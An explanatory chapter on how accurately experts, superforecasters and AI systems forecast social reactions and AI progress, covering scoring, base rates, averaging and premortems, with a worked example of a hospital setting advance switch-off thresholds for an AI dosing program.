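A score of 1 means that the forecast was as far off as a simple assumption would have been in the earlier data, namely that each month would match the one before. On average, the teams did worse than a score of 1 on nine of the 12 measures in the first tournament and eight in the second. Because the pandemic made this a harsh standard, the researchers also applied three simple methods to the same months: the historical average, a straight trend line, and a random walk, which adds past changes at random to the latest figure. The social scientists reliably beat all three methods on one measure in the first tournament and five in the second. In the first tournament, they did no better than 802 members of the public on eight of the 12 measures.

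About half the teams relied on theory or intuition alone, and they were less accurate than teams that used the past data. Simple statistical models were more accurate than complicated ones, and teams did better if a member had published on the topic or had entered a forecasting tournament before. These advantages were small, though, and a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

Many of the measures moved sharply in the first six months of the pandemic, then began to return to their old levels. The teams had mostly started their forecasts from the latest figures, so they missed the sharp moves and did better on the later months. A leader who surveys the public in the week after an AI accident could make the opposite mistake, by assuming that a temporary change in mood will last.

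In a parallel project, Cendri Hutcherson and colleagues asked 717 psychological scientists in spring 2020 to predict the direction of various social trends. On average, the scientists did about as well as chance. In PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023), one of the researchers called the tournament results "similarly disappointing" but said that social science should still inform policy.

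A psychologist who knows one hospital well may predict its nurses better than these scientists predicted the United States. The start of a pandemic is also an unusually hard time to forecast, but that is when leaders most want advice.

### Behavioural advice during COVID-19

In March 2020, British officials suggested that people would tire of restrictions imposed too early, and more than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence. Anna Petherick and colleagues later examined surveys from 14 countries and found that physical distancing declined slightly during 2020 while mask wearing rose, so the limited fatigue was a weak reason to delay restrictions.

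Hans IJzerman and colleagues warned in 2020 that much psychological research was not ready to guide decisions in a crisis. They proposed nine levels of evidence, modelled on the scale NASA uses for new technology. A laboratory finding would have to hold up in other populations and in settings similar to those where it would be used before anyone relied on it in an emergency.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, behavioural scientists gave some prominent advice. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2023) checked 19 claims from it against 747 research articles. Two teams of reviewers found evidence on 18 of the claims and agreed that it supported 16. For example, trusted leaders and positive social norms seemed to increase compliance. But messages that stressed the benefit to oneself or the protection of others had no effect, although both had sounded sensible.

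This record is much better than the tournament results would suggest, probably because the task was easier. The advice covered only which factors would matter and in which direction, whereas tournament forecasters had to give a number for every month. Some claims were also too broad to be likely to fail, such as that political polarisation would affect how well policies worked. After an AI accident, a leader could reasonably trust a psychologist who says that a respected doctor will be more persuasive than a press officer, but an estimate that the doctor will keep the support of 80 percent of patients deserves much less trust.

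### Forecasts of human extinction

Between June and October 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were 32 AI experts, 48 experts on other dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting near-term events. Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023, and Mandel (2023) gives the main figures in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters.

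AI experts also disagreed among themselves about this risk more than the other groups did. Participants discussed the questions for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's estimates much. If both groups had been weighing the same evidence carefully, their estimates should have moved closer together. Perhaps they started from different assumptions that no argument could settle, or defended their views more freely because nobody could score the answers for decades.

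These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, since participants made them before ChatGPT existed. More recent forecasts concern less extreme outcomes. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Their median estimate was 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). These figures can't show whether experts have become more worried about extinction, because they concern a different event and depend on the pace of progress.

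For most organisations, the panel's forecast of a smaller disaster is more useful. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event does occur, experts thought it equally likely to come before or after 2035. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate for the next nine years:

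0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31

or nearly one in three. The public's median for the event by 2050 was only 35 percent.

### How forecasts of AI progress fared

Thirty-eight of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament now have answers, including four about how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the chance that participants gave to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

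| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. However, one surprise about language models could explain all four misses, so they are weaker evidence of a general bias than four unrelated mistakes would be. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

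Experts are sometimes more surprised by AI progress than professional forecasters are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up starting in 2021, in which professional forecasters underestimated AI's scores and experts underestimated them even more.

People who follow AI closely have done better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom expected very capable AI within 15 years. They predicted a score of 40 percent on a test of extremely hard maths problems, and the best system reached 40.7 percent. On cybersecurity competition tasks they predicted 62 percent, and the result was 82 percent. They were further off on revenue, predicting a combined annualised total of $16 billion for three leading AI companies, but the total was $30.4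 billion.

They also overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4 percent. The actual figure was about 0.6 percent. A forecast of no change would have been off by 0.2 percentage points instead of 1.4. People worried about AI may assume everyone else is about to become worried too.

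A later forecast fared badly within about 14 months. *Introducing LEAP* describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. In August and September 2025, the institute asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 20 percent by 2030, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025). In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. OpenAI had released a solution to another that September.

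An event with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the experts were careless. Some of them were also forecasting how long the prize process would take, since the rules require at least two years between publication and payment. But others had wrongly argued that current AI could not do such creative mathematics at all.

The panel has since raised its expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts, made nine months apart, of how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Both groups made the later forecasts in April and May 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and the autumn's results in mathematics.

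### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar to the one at hand, and a base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them. Starting from a base rate keeps forecasters from basing an estimate only on a vivid story. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that forecasters who reported using reference classes tended to be more accurate in a four-year geopolitical tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies.

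A base rate is reliable only while the process that produced it continues. Many sceptics on the Millennium Prize question pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That rate gives

2 ÷ 25 = 8 percent

for any two-year period, close to the experts' median for 2027. The calculation was reasonable, but almost none of those 25 years included an AI system that could do research mathematics.

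Mandel points out that one reason estimates of extinction risk vary so much is that there is no close class of past events to compare it with. The reaction of governments is slightly easier to forecast. Kidd (2022), in *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"*, asked whether COVID-19 and Hiroshima could serve as guides. A nuclear arms race followed Hiroshima, and governments did not ban risky virus research after COVID-19. Two cases can suggest possibilities to plan for, but they are too few to estimate a probability from.

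### Averaging independent forecasts

Suppose three managers predict what percentage of patients will refuse an AI service after an accident. They say 20, 30 and 55, and the true figure turns out to be 40. They miss by 20, 10 and 15 points, but their average, 35, misses by only 5. This works because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. In general,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

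which here is 25 = 241.7 − 216.7. The average can therefore never do worse than the typical individual by this measure, and it gains most when people disagree.

In the 2022 tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, a large gain. But combining forecasts can't remove a mistake that everyone shares, and the median still did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

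The accuracy of an average also depends on whose forecasts go into it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between professional forecasters and AI systems in which a pool of the ten best systems finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a pool of all 274 finished about 12 points behind. An organisation should therefore prefer people with a record of accuracy. It should also collect their forecasts before they meet, because forecasts given after the director has spoken are partly copies of the director's.

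### Training people and keeping score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Tournament organisers often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training in probability and common biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in each year of the tournament. That is a good return on an hour, though people who volunteer for forecasting tournaments may learn more from such training than a reluctant executive would.

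An organisation can also correct forecasts after collecting them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) adjusts political experts' predictions because those experts have tended to be too pessimistic. Such corrections require a record of earlier forecasts and their outcomes, which few organisations keep.

### Imagining failure in advance

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why before anyone discusses it. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007, partly to let people voice doubts without seeming disloyal. A 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues examined the explanations people produced when they imagined an event as past. Klein cited it as showing that this makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for the event, but the experiment could not have checked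 whether the explanations were correct, because the events were hypothetical.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem more directly in 2010. They asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic using different methods. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. That helps if the team was overconfident, but nobody carried out the plan, so we can't tell whether the doubts were justified. Earlier experiments found that imagining an event can make it seem more likely, so a premortem may also raise unwarranted doubts.

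Scenario exercises carry the same danger. In research for a 2005 book, Philip Tetlock found that thinking through many scenarios led some political experts to assign them probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using scenarios to prepare for advanced AI without first agreeing on how likely it is, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. On this view, an exercise succeeds if it exposes a gap in preparation, such as nobody knowing who can switch the system off at night.

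However, governments don't always fix the gaps that exercises reveal. In 2016 a British exercise called Cygnus showed that the country could not cope with a severe flu pandemic, but the government had not carried out most of the recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

### Deciding beforehand when to act

Sarma and colleagues also advise governments to name the events that would make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. A threshold set in advance is harder to explain away than a worrying result that arrives on the day of a launch. Organisations come to normalise deviance by explaining away such results.

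The best evidence for this comes from studies of individuals. In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests and found that people reached their goals substantially more often if they had decided in advance "if X happens, I will do Y". Most of those goals were personal, such as exercising, and people did not lose money by sticking to their plans. NASA's managers, by contrast, repeatedly waived their own constraint on shuttle launches. A threshold is likely to work better if somebody outside the project has to approve any exception.

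Expected cost gives a starting point for setting the level. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a share r of a loss L, it is worth taking when the probability p of the loss satisfies

p > C ÷ (r × L)

If pausing a system costs £100,000 and would prevent half of a £10 million loss, pausing is worth the cost when the probability of that loss is above 2 percent. This calculation is of little help for a catastrophe, because both the loss and its probability are too uncertain.

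### Testing messages before a crisis

The COVID-19 review found that two sensible-sounding kinds of message made no difference, which is a reason to test messages instead of guessing. Katherine Milkman and colleagues gave another in a 2021 study, which tested 54 programmes for encouraging exercise among 61,293 members of an American gym chain and recorded their visits. Outside judges, including behavioural scientists, failed to predict which programmes would work best, and only 8 percent of the programmes had a measurable effect after they ended.

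No published trial seems to have tested a message written in advance for an AI accident. Trials of messages about AI risk have mostly measured people's concern within minutes of the message. A hospital testing its own draft would need to track what patients did afterward, including whether they stopped taking medicine they needed. A test in calm conditions may also be a poor predictor of what frightened people would do.

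### Asking an AI system

Leaders can now get a forecast from an AI system in minutes. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison relied on extrapolation because the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In the contest Wilson describes, the professionals' lead was far too small to rule out chance.

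Leaders mostly need answers to conditional questions, which are harder, such as what will happen to refusals *if* the hospital discloses an error on the first day. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Even an accurate answer may not show a leader what to do. Hospitals that disclose quickly might see fewer refusals only because their errors tend to be less embarrassing.

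### The limits of short-range tests

The evidence for averaging, training, comparison classes and skilled forecasters, human or artificial, comes almost entirely from questions that have since been answered, most of them within months or a few years. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters distinguished what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Forecasts for 2100 have to look more than 26,000 days ahead. Premortems, scenario exercises and thresholds have weaker support, because researchers have rarely tested whether they improve decisions over any time span.

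In the 2022 tournament, correlations were close to zero between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks. A government therefore can't decide between the estimates of 3 percent and 0.38 percent by choosing the best short-range forecasters.

Waiting won't settle which estimate is more accurate either. If humanity survives to 2100, the Brier score will be 0.0009 for the first estimate and 0.00001 for the second, so both will look excellent. A forecaster could be wrong by a factor of ten about extinction and never receive feedback, whereas tournament forecasters learn the outcomes of dozens of questions a year.

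A leader can still use these methods on the parts of the problem that will have answers soon, such as whether a system passes a test or how staff behave after an accident.

### A worked example: a death at the hospital

Suppose the hospital with the dosing program wants to prepare for the day when the program recommends a tenfold overdose, a nurse gives it and the patient dies. All the figures here are invented. Managers first replace "how will people react?" with questions that will have clear answers:

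- Will more than 5 percent of patients ask, within a month, for doctors to set their doses without AI?
- What share of the program's doses will nurses be checking after three months?

To estimate a base rate for patients' reactions, the managers find 20 deaths at other hospitals to which a machine or program contributed. In six of these cases, more than 5 percent of patients refused the equipment afterwards, so the base rate is 30 percent. With only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 12 and 54 percent.

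They then adjust for features that set their case apart. It is easiest to do this with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, which start at 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43. The managers multiply by 1.5 because AI seems newer and less well understood than an infusion pump, and by 1.5 again because refusing would cost a patient nothing. They multiply by 0.7 because the hospital plans to explain on the first day what it knows and doesn't know. They don't adjust for the death itself, since all 20 cases involved one. The result is

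0.43 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.68

which corresponds to a probability of about 40 percent. The multipliers are guesses, so two colleagues make their own estimates separately. They arrive at 25 and 45 percent, and the hospital uses the median of the three, 40 percent.

The best reference class for nurses is the hospital's own history. After earlier near misses, the share of doses they checked rose from 10 to 60 percent within a week, then fell to 20 percent after three months. A death is more serious, so the managers forecast 30 percent at three months this time. Most doses would again go unchecked, so the managers immediately change the plan and decide to have software pick out the riskiest 50 of the day's 1,000 doses. Checking these takes nurses a little over three hours, at four minutes each.

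Finally, they write down what would make them change course, and who has to act.

| What the hospital watches | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful recommendations in a full two-week review | 12 or more | The chief pharmacist switches the program off |
| Patients asking for doses without AI | Over 5% in any week | Managers move extra pharmacists to the wards |
| Riskiest doses that nurses leave unchecked | Over 10% in any week | The pharmacy holds those doses until someone signs |
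| Patients who stop taking prescribed medicine | More than in any week of the past year | The medical director changes the public message that day |

The threshold of 12 harmful recommendations a fortnight comes from comparing the program with doctors working without it. The program normally makes one harmful recommendation in 2,000 doses, or about seven a fortnight. Suppose the doctors would make twice as many harmful errors. Switching the program off then makes sense only if its error rate has at least doubled, to 14 or more a fortnight. If errors occur independently, the chance of 12 or more is about 5 percent in a normal fortnight and about 74 percent at the doubled rate. With a lower threshold, the hospital would catch more real failures but would also switch off a sound program more often. Reviewing every dose also takes about 67 hours of work a day, so the hospital couldn't keep it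 up for long.

If the accident happens and few patients refuse, the 40 percent forecast will get a Brier score of 0.16, worse than the base rate's 0.09. One accident can't show whether the adjustments were a mistake, but a group of hospitals that recorded both forecasts for every serious incident could find out after a few dozen incidents.
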